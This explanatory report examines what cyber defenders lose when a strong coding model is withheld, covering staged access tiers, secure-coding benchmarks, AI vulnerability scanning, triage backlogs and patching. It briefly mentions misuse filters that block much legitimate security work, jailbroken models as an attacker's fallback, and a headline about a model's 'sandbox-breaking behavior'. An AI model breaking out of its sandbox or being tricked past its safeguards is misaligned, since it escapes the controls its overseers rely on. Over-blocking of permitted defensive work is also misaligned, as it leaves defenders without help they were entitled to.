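# What cyber defenders lose when a strong coding model is withheld from everyone

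## What it means to withhold a coding model from everyone

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, can write computer code as well as ordinary text, and can find mistakes in code that other people wrote. Some of those mistakes let attackers break in, so whoever controls an unusually strong model has to decide who may use it. In 2026 Anthropic, a US company, kept one such model from the public, switched off two more after a government order, and later stopped the general release of new ones. Each decision kept a tool from attackers but could also keep it from the people who defend computer systems. How much those defenders lose depends on who goes without the model and what defenders can use instead.

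### Why one ability comes with the other

Suppose a web service lets people upload photographs. Each file begins with the length of its caption, and the program copies that many characters into a space with room for 200. The programmer forgot to check that the caption would fit. If a file gives a length of 5,000, the program writes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a file built so that the overflow crashes the service or makes it run the attacker's commands.

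Somebody then reports the flaw to the program's maintainers. They start with triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. If another part of the program already rejects such files, the report is a false alarm. If the service does crash, they work out whether any stranger on the internet could cause the crash or only a logged-in employee. Then they write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is a single line that refuses captions over 200 characters. They test that ordinary photographs still load, then publish a new version. The new version protects a company running the service only once that company installs it, which can mean a restart at night or permission from another department. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the two versions, notice the added line and work backwards to the flaw.

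To write the upload function correctly, review someone else's or attack the service, a model has to recognize that the number in the file might be false. The tasks differ only at the end, when a defender needs the missing check and an attacker needs the malicious file. Much of the remaining skill overlaps too, since developing an exploit, like debugging, is largely a matter of running a program, seeing how it fails and trying again.

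Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to give selected defenders early access, describes the company's Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". ("Agentic" means that the model carries out many steps on its own.) So a developer that withholds the whole model because it can hack other people's software also withholds a tool for writing and reviewing code.

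The alternative is to release the model behind a misuse classifier, a filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. Harmful requests can be hard to identify, because a maintainer and a thief may ask for the memory errors in a file in the same words. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of its November model, Fable 5.2, than with the previous version, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If both statements are right, many of the earlier blocks had stopped work that posed little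 danger.

The two abilities may grow at different rates, so a model could become much better at writing exploits but only slightly better at writing secure code.

### Three forms of access

Withholding a coding model from everyone means that no outside customer can use it, not even trusted defenders. The developer's own staff may still use the model. The podcaster Patel (2026) objects to this practice in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, arguing that a model too untrustworthy for the public is too untrustworthy to build its successor. Government testers may also have access, since an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release.

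Under staged access, selected defenders get the model before the general public. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the most developed example, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, sets out its three tiers:

- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Security teams that protect their own organisation's systems can apply, as can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
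- Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Review may take a few weeks, and individual researchers are not eligible.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a limited group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, telecom networks and flight software. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

These tiers change what a user can get from the same model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. For a user outside the programme, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. So even an approved defender works with a restricted model, though a test of attack skills exaggerates how much the restriction matters to someone who mostly analyses malware.

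The last form is general release with misuse classifiers. Anyone can use the model, but the classifiers can block particular requests. When the classifier on Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Opus 4.8. The user loses whatever Fable 5.2 would have done better on that request.

Developers combine these forms. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strict filters, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2, with looser ones. Business customers outside the verification programme can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security.

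### The episodes of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access through Project Glasswing, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
- 12 June: Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations.
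- 30 November: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.)

Of these, only the June shutdown clearly withheld a model from everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the government's order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Anthropic said that in practice it could comply only by suspending all customers. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* confirms that the suspension also covered the Mythos version, so the vetted organisations lost the new model along with the public.

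Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but in April it chose staged access, starting with a group of partners. Many of them had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and by June Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations. Several of the first partners are keystone defenders, such as operating-system vendors and cloud providers, whose fixes protect many other organisations. A hospital with old machines and two security staff did not get the model, but it could still receive the patches that came out of the programme.

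The November pause is harder to classify, partly because Amodei announced two delays in one essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats them as one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) separates them, which fits Amodei's words better. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, which Anthropic has moved from November to January for its next model. This takes no existing tool away from defenders, because Anthropic's current models remain as available as before, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The other delay, a pause on releases, has already pushed back some launches. It has no fixed end date and depends on the quality of the filters. Amodei's stated reason was that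 these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

It is unclear whether trusted defenders have the models that the public is waiting for. Amodei wrote of pausing "general release", which could still allow staged access. The best evidence that such access continues is Anthropic's October description of the verification programme, in which the company promised every tier its most capable models "and new models moving forward". But Anthropic made that promise almost two months before the pause was disclosed, and it set no deadline for any particular model. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without fresh approval only for the models they already used, so a new model may well need a new decision. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened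 its monitoring, so outside customers probably did not have that model in the meantime.

The November pause is most likely a form of staged access, perhaps with an initial period in which at least one model is withheld from everyone. Trusted defenders keep Mythos 5.2 either way. A longer and more complete withholding is still possible. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in late November that staff at both companies worry that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

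### What defenders still have

In June, defenders still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so nobody went back to reading code by hand. The loss from withholding, or forgone defensive value, is therefore the harm that defenders would have prevented with the withheld model, minus the harm they prevent with the best model they can still use, called the next-best model. The withheld model's improvement over the next-best model is the marginal gain. The same subtraction applies to attackers, who also keep their next-best model.

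The estimated loss from withholding a model depends on what defenders would use instead. In a benchmark from November, Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities each of its models would rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, or about 1,640, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. The marginal gain from Mythos 5.2 on this test is therefore about 150 flaws, though an estimate that assumed defenders had no AI at all might count all 1,640 as lost.

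That figure could also understate the gap between the models, since the stronger one missed roughly 190 flaws and the weaker one roughly 340. The flaws that a weaker model misses may also be the ones that matter most in code that earlier models have already searched. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures on the Firefox browser. That is a far larger gain than the benchmark suggests, although his comparison is with a different model. The benchmark is also built from published vulnerabilities, so it contains only flaws that somebody was able to find.

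The next-best model also differs from user to user. An approved security team can fall back on a strong model with fewer automatic blocks than the public gets. A small company outside any programme has the filtered version, which still handles code review, known patches and the search for flaws in the company's own source code. An attacker might have a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked past its safeguards) or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The next-best model depends, too, on whether one developer withholds its model or all of them do. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so when only one withholds, the next-best model may be a rival's and not far behind.

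The ability to switch models also matters, because an organization may be able to obtain another model but not use it right away. A bank may need a new contract and a security review before its programmers can send code to a different supplier. Attackers don't need these approvals, but they may still have to rebuild their tools around the new model or find a new way past its filters. The common view that they switch freely, and so lose little when a single model disappears, may therefore understate their loss.

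The effect of withholding a model also depends on adoption lag, the time from a model's release to its routine use in an organisation. If a hospital needs a year to approve the model, a two-month delay in release may still affect it, depending on when that year starts. If the hospital can begin its review only once the model is out, it finishes two months later than it otherwise would have, even though it seems to lose nothing during the delay itself.

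The remaining quantity is the capacity to patch, which covers everything between discovering a flaw and installing its fix. When launching its Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) wrote that finding vulnerabilities is easier than ever but that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If the maintainers of the photograph service already have more confirmed flaws than they can fix before spring, a model that finds more mostly adds to their backlog, unless it can also triage the flaws and write the patches.

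## Security of the new code a stronger model writes

Safer new code would help defenders even where maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, because a flaw that is never written doesn't need to be triaged or patched. It also takes little extra effort, since programmers get the benefit by doing their ordinary work with a better model. The size of the benefit depends on how much less often the withheld model writes vulnerabilities than the next-best model does. In the 2026 tests, that difference is smaller than the general progress of coding models would suggest.

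### How flaws get into generated code

Coding models learn from code that people have written, and much of that code is unsafe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java service that had to import archives whose entries were in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, read each entry with the parser's default one-line call, which lets the uploaded file specify any Java class for the program to load and so gives an attacker a way in. The model then wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden attack tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same parser.

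Good recall of existing code can hurt security as well as help it. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six models. Fable 5 reproduced the original project's code word for word, including the original vulnerability, more often than the other five.

Another cause is missing context. A model writing the upload function for the photograph service can determine from the code that the caption has room for 200 characters, but somebody has to specify whether strangers may open a photo marked private. Across the six models, Wu and colleagues got working code without the targeted flaw in 34.3% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the needed check is usually local, and in 0.7% of attempts on tasks where the program had to withhold certain data.

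Users seldom mention security in their requests and tend to accept a program once it does what they asked. Developers similarly train models by rewarding code that passes tests. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why models make code secure mainly as a side effect of writing it well.

### Two scores for the same program

Benchmarks for secure coding test both whether a program works and whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 scenarios, each describing the server side of a web application, with different programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. The model writes the application, the graders start it in an isolated container, and functional tests check that it behaves as described. Then the graders attack it with prepared exploits and search the container for leaked passwords and other traces.

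The attack tests mean little alone, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. The main score is therefore the share of tasks on which the program both works and resists the attacks. A model can score high on working code but low on this measure. Exploits succeeded against roughly half of the working BaxBench applications, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

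Later in 2025, Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a harder test, SusVibes, from 186 feature requests in real open-source projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% were secure. Adding vulnerability hints to the requests did not solve the problem.

The fullest results from 2026 are those of Wu and colleagues. They started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects and turned each into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a large part of the source code. The instructions described what the code should do and left security out. Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. Fable 5 had the best combined score, 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then ran four of the other models again with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

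| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For anyone deciding whether to withhold a model, the differences between rows matter more than the low scores in every row. Of the 450 tasks, Fable 5 secured 113 and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 111. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 and switched to GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost two secure tasks, and could have gained almost a hundred by adding the sentence about security. GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July, so it was unavailable during the June shutdown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was available by then, so anyone free to use a Chinese model would have lost at most about seven percentage points on this test.

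The marginal gain may be somewhat larger than these totals imply. Anthropic's own safety filters rejected some of Fable 5's attempts, and those count as failures. The models also succeed on different tasks, and Fable 5 secured 19 that none of the other five models did. A team that had several models check each other's work would lose some coverage if any one of them were withheld.

These percentages exaggerate how often AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Both SusVibes and the newer benchmark use places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases. The people who first wrote that code would therefore score zero. The selection probably has less effect on a comparison between two models on the same tasks.

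### Whether newer models write safer code

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wessling that 45% of generated samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. The second part of that finding no longer holds in general. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive generations from each, on 119 short programming tasks with 100 attempts at each task. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first, but some of the working code was still insecure.

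The gap between the number of programs that work and the number that are also secure can stay wide even as the code gets safer. Out of 100 attempts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, produced about 69 working programs, of which about 31 were insecure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, produced about 94, of which 28 were insecure. The insecure share of working programs fell from about 45% to about 30%, but the number of insecure programs barely changed because many more attempts worked.

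Progress isn't steady either. OpenAI's gap shrank from about 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, then rose to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the weakness types that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. Some of the newest flagship models also introduced a weakness that their predecessors had avoided by using a plain text search. The newer models treated the user's search term as a pattern, and a crafted pattern can tie up the program indefinitely. A company that gets a new model two months late might avoid a step backwards on a particular kind of flaw.

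The tasks in this study are single functions, far shorter than those of Wu and colleagues, which probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two. A short function gives a model few chances to neglect security while getting the rest of the code to work. No comparable series of results covers several generations of models on large programs. The response to reminders may be a sign of improvement. Hints didn't fix the problem on SusVibes in 2025, but in 2026 a general one-sentence reminder raised the scores of three of four models by 15 to 21 points. This is weak evidence, because the tasks and the hints were different.

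### Generated code in real repositories

Field studies avoid artificially chosen tasks, but they provide little evidence about differences between models. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites Fu and colleagues, who examined code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in public projects. They detected weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. In a later study cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, either by their owners or on the basis of other signs. The rate was highest for Python, where 12.1% of files had at least one detectable weakness.

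The two studies sampled different code and counted different units, so the difference between 29.5% and 12.1% does not show a decline. Schreiber and Tippe also relied on CodeQL, a program that scans source code for known unsafe patterns. Such scanners miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues report a case in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. Scanners also raise false alarms, so the true rate could be higher or lower than a field study's figure, though it is probably higher.

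To estimate how a delay affects the security of new code, researchers would need the flaw rates of two models used by similar programmers on similar work. Even comparisons between human and AI code are scarce. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes the security evidence as "fragmented" and existing direct comparisons as narrow. The benchmarks are therefore the best available guide to how much more secure a stronger model's new code would be.

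### When a better model leads to more code

Those benchmarks also hold the amount of work fixed, while a stronger model may lead people to write more code. Suppose a company writes 10,000 lines a month with its current model, at two flaws per thousand lines, and so adds 20 flaws a month. A stronger model that halves the flaw rate would cut that to 10 if the company kept writing 10,000 lines. If the model also doubled the company's output, the company would still add 20 flaws a month.

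The number of new flaws is the flaw rate times the amount of code, so a stronger model reduces it only if the rate falls by a larger factor than the amount of code grows. For example, a company that would have added 20 flaws would add 15 if its flaw rate halved and it wrote 50% more code.

The company in the doubling case still gains twice the software, but that benefit is economic, and delaying it doesn't reduce the harm defenders prevent. The extra code may, however, replace older programs that have more flaws per line, which would lower the total number of flaws. Or it may put software where there was none, connecting a new machine or customer database to the internet, in which case 20 flaws could expose more than the earlier 20 did.

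It is largely unknown how much more code gets written with a stronger model than with the next-best one. At some firms, the room for growth through first-time adoption is shrinking. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents already generate 75% of its new code. Moving from one strong model to another released a few months later seems unlikely to double the amount of code or halve the flaw rate.

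### Flaws that remain after the delay

Flaws introduced during a delay remain after it ends. Suppose the same company, with output fixed at 10,000 lines a month, has to wait two months for the stronger model. It writes 40 flaws in that time instead of 20. Its new code improves as soon as the model arrives, but the 20 extra flaws are already in its products.

How much the extra flaws matter depends on how long they stay in the code. Because they build up gradually over the two months, the exposure by release day is only 20 flaw-months (one flaw-month is one flaw present for one month). If each flaw survives for three years on average, the total is 720 flaw-months, so an estimate that stops at release day would miss nearly all of the exposure.

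The effect in this example is large because it assumes the stronger model halves the flaw rate. The share of Gemini's code that was insecure fell by a third over two years. At that pace, a model six months ahead of its closest rival would have a flaw rate about a tenth lower, and the two-month delay would leave four extra flaws instead of 20. The three-year lifetime is also an assumption, and the stronger model can shorten it once it is available to review the older code.

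Flaws in existing code can also lead models to write new ones. Sun and colleagues took 20 known memory-safety flaws in real C and C++ projects, removed the code around each, and asked coding agents to write it again. They tested the agents on two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the proper check. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check and 42% when it did not. The average drop across five models was 35 points. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so stronger models are also affected.

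The effect was much smaller where the new program didn't depend on the old code. When agents wrote a new web application next to insecure but unrelated ones, their combined score fell by an average of 3.4 points compared with working in an empty project. Secure applications raised it by 4.4 points. When the existing applications were insecure, the common instruction to follow the existing code style increased GLM-5.3's loss from 4.5 points to 9.0.

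A delay could therefore lead to more flaws even after it ends, because later work could have copied the safer code that the stronger model would have written. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues deliberately made the similar code consistently secure or insecure, while a two-month delay changes only a small part of a large codebase. Their experiment also follows a single step of copying rather than years of it.

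In the same experiment, agents asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs identified the flaw they had just introduced in about 70% of cases. A company limited to the next-best model could therefore recover some of the lost security with little extra effort, by having the model review its code before anyone accepts it. The 70% figure doesn't account for the false alarms such a review would raise on good code.

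### Proofs that code cannot crash

A more ambitious use of strong models is to prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind. In a project announced in October, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build new software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs took a few weeks.

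In fuzz testing, a small program feeds a library huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes, so it can only catch failures on the inputs it tries. Anthropic restated 239 existing fuzz tests as mathematical claims that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. In the process, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

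The guarantee covers only the library functions that those 239 tests reach. It assumes a single-threaded program with all its components built in, and as OpenNET points out, it excludes faulty hardware. It also applies only to code compiled for RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 family is far more widely used and harder to model, and presents a first proof for a complete x86 program. A memory error in the source code would usually show up on both kinds of processor, so the RISC-V proofs are good evidence for x86 users, but not a guarantee.

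Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to the phrase "formally verified software". A proof establishes particular properties, and it depends on descriptions of the processor and of Linux that people must get right. A no-crash proof for the photograph service would rule out the caption overflow but would not reveal that any visitor can open private albums, the kind of flaw on which the models in Wu and colleagues' study did worst.

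Proofs can cover confidentiality if someone first states precisely what must stay secret. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents had proved several confidentiality properties for the code behind Signal, the encrypted messenger, including that stealing the current keys does not expose earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Readers have to trust those specifications and the description of the processor, which together run to about 26,000 lines.

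When a model is withheld, defenders lose less in proving properties of code than in everyday coding. Another developer can evidently do similar work. A proof, like a patch, also helps people who have never used the model that produced it, so a company could keep its model from every customer and still have its staff prove properties of the libraries those customers use.

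## Reviewing existing code and patching its flaws

Programmers wrote most of the software in use today before strong coding models existed, so even a model that wrote flawless new code would leave many old flaws for attackers to exploit. To remove an old flaw, defenders scan the code, reproduce the suspected flaw, triage it, disclose it to the maintainers, and then write, test, release and install a patch. In 2026 stronger models made scanning and reproducing much faster. The speed of the later steps still depends mostly on people, which limits how much defenders lose when they have to scan with a weaker model.

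### Scanning and reproducing

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the company scans the code of its Firefox browser. The model works inside a harness, a program that lets it read the source code, run commands and see the results. Engineers point it at one file and tell it that the file contains a bug. The model guesses where, writes a test case meant to trigger the bug, runs it and checks for a memory error. If there is none, it drops the guess or tries another. Mozilla runs many of these searches in parallel on temporary machines.

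Running tests matters as much as reading the code. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. A report is far quicker to check when it includes a file that crashes the browser.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying that scanning with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and scanning with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Anthropic presents the 271 fixes as more than a tenfold gain over Opus 4.6.

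Part of that gain came from the harness. The 22 flaws seem to date from an early collaboration in which Anthropic sent its findings to Mozilla. Mozilla then built its own harness, tuned it with Opus 4.6 and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of further flaws with that model, all before Mythos Preview arrived. Mythos Preview's own contribution is therefore probably well below tenfold, though neither company compares the two models in the same harness for the same number of hours.

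Mozilla would keep scanning for flaws if it lost its strongest model. It calls swapping another model into the finished pipeline "trivial", and about 37 of the flaws it fixed in April came from other models in the same pipeline. Mozilla said it had seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model's advantage was speed, since no human team could have found 271 flaws in a few weeks.

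Mozilla publishes its fixes, so outsiders can check them. For most other partners in Project Glasswing, the only source is Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate lower than human testers'. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But "before" may mean with older models, conventional tools or people reading code, so these figures don't show how much better the model is than the next-best one.

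The next-best model could already find many vulnerabilities. In February, Anthropic said its team had used Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, to find over 500 in open-source code.

### Triage and disclosure

A company that scans its own code can choose which findings to look at. Open-source maintainers get reports from strangers, so somebody has to check the findings before they take up the maintainers' time. When Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, it hired six outside security firms to help check the findings. A firm reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity, and somebody checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The first column of the table shows how many of the flaws that the model rated high or critical had reached each stage by 22 May. The second shows later counts for flaws of every severity, from the dashboard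 that Anthropic (2026) updates.

| | Rated high or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms or Anthropic | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The 530 disclosed flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for raw findings. Anthropic gave three reasons why so few had patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers conventionally get before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many already had too much work, and several told Anthropic to slow down.

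Maintainers patched flaws at a nearly constant pace of a little over 20 a week between May and November, while the total number of disclosed flaws more than tripled. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) put the May totals for all severities at 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cited a dashboard figure of 421 patched by late August. By 2 November the number was 629. At this pace, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the 4,458 reports without a patch, if all of them needed one.

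The steady pace suggests, but doesn't prove, that maintainers were close to their limit. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old in November, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the gap to what each count includes. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched after receiving a report but that aren't marked "fixed" there. The larger number is the better measure of protection. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest too.

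VulnCheck's argument about the work that the reports create is stronger. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. By November the count of direct reports was down to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers probably checked the same flaw twice.

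The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that the other six were of low severity. Anthropic's dashboard lists a far higher share, 94% of checked findings, as real. However, outside firms have checked only a sixth of all findings, and Anthropic counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix as real. Curl is also a single, heavily scrutinised project, so its results may be unusually bad.

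The model also overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with time for only one fix this week can't rely on Claude's rating to choose it. More accurate ratings would be a gain from a stronger model, but there is no comparison of how accurately successive models rate severity.

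For now, people still judge security reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the security team for PHP, a programming language for websites, gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it. The team is a small group of volunteers and contractors.

### Writing and testing a patch

If a strong model could also write the patches, the backlog would matter less. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, and a patch counted if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody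 had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

So automatic patching worked reasonably well with the models of mid-2025, all of them weaker than anything a developer would withhold now. This is evidence against the claim that defenders need the strongest model to write patches. When that model is withheld, they lose the difference in patch quality between it and the next-best one, which the contest did not measure. Passing a test suite is also easier than satisfying a maintainer, who has to support the change for years.

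Such systems went into ordinary use in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, drafts a patch for each validated finding and puts it on a separate copy of the code for review. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says, "Nothing ships without your approval." The model does some of the diagnosis and writes the patch, but a person still decides whether the change is right.

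That decision can be most of the work. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla reports that better models also produce better test cases and clearer explanations of each bug, which should shorten the work of fixing it. Even so, its engineers describe long days and write that every bug takes care and attention to fix properly.

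### Why owners patch faster than volunteers

In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the generally available Opus 4.7. In roughly the same period, Anthropic could cite only 97 patched open-source flaws from months of scanning with the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is because the businesses were mostly fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

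If the company running the photograph service wrote the code with the caption overflow itself, a programmer there can add the missing check in the morning, run the tests and update the company's servers in the afternoon, without having to tell anyone outside. If the overflow is in an open-source library, a volunteer first has to work out whether a stranger's report is true. Other programs may depend on long captions, so the fix might break software the volunteer has never seen. The volunteer then agrees on a release date with the companies that distribute the library, publishes the new version and an advisory, and hopes that thousands of users install it.

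The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, how many companies were involved, or how many findings those companies left unpatched. Companies also choose when to scan, and probably do it when they have time to act on the results.

Still, it suggests that a business would keep most of the benefit if only the strongest model were withheld. The business could continue scanning and patching with a public model, and the first scan of old code is likely to find the easy flaws whichever model runs it.

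A business with paid programmers can also fix the flaws that only the stronger model finds, so it loses out when it doesn't get them. A volunteer who is already months behind loses less, because the extra findings would have joined the queue. Well-staffed defenders that many others rely on, such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and the operating-system vendors, therefore lose the most when a model is withheld from everyone, and staged access gives the model to those organisations.

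### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its language, which runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. A request that hit the limit at the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as finished. An attacker who timed this well could run code on the server without logging in.

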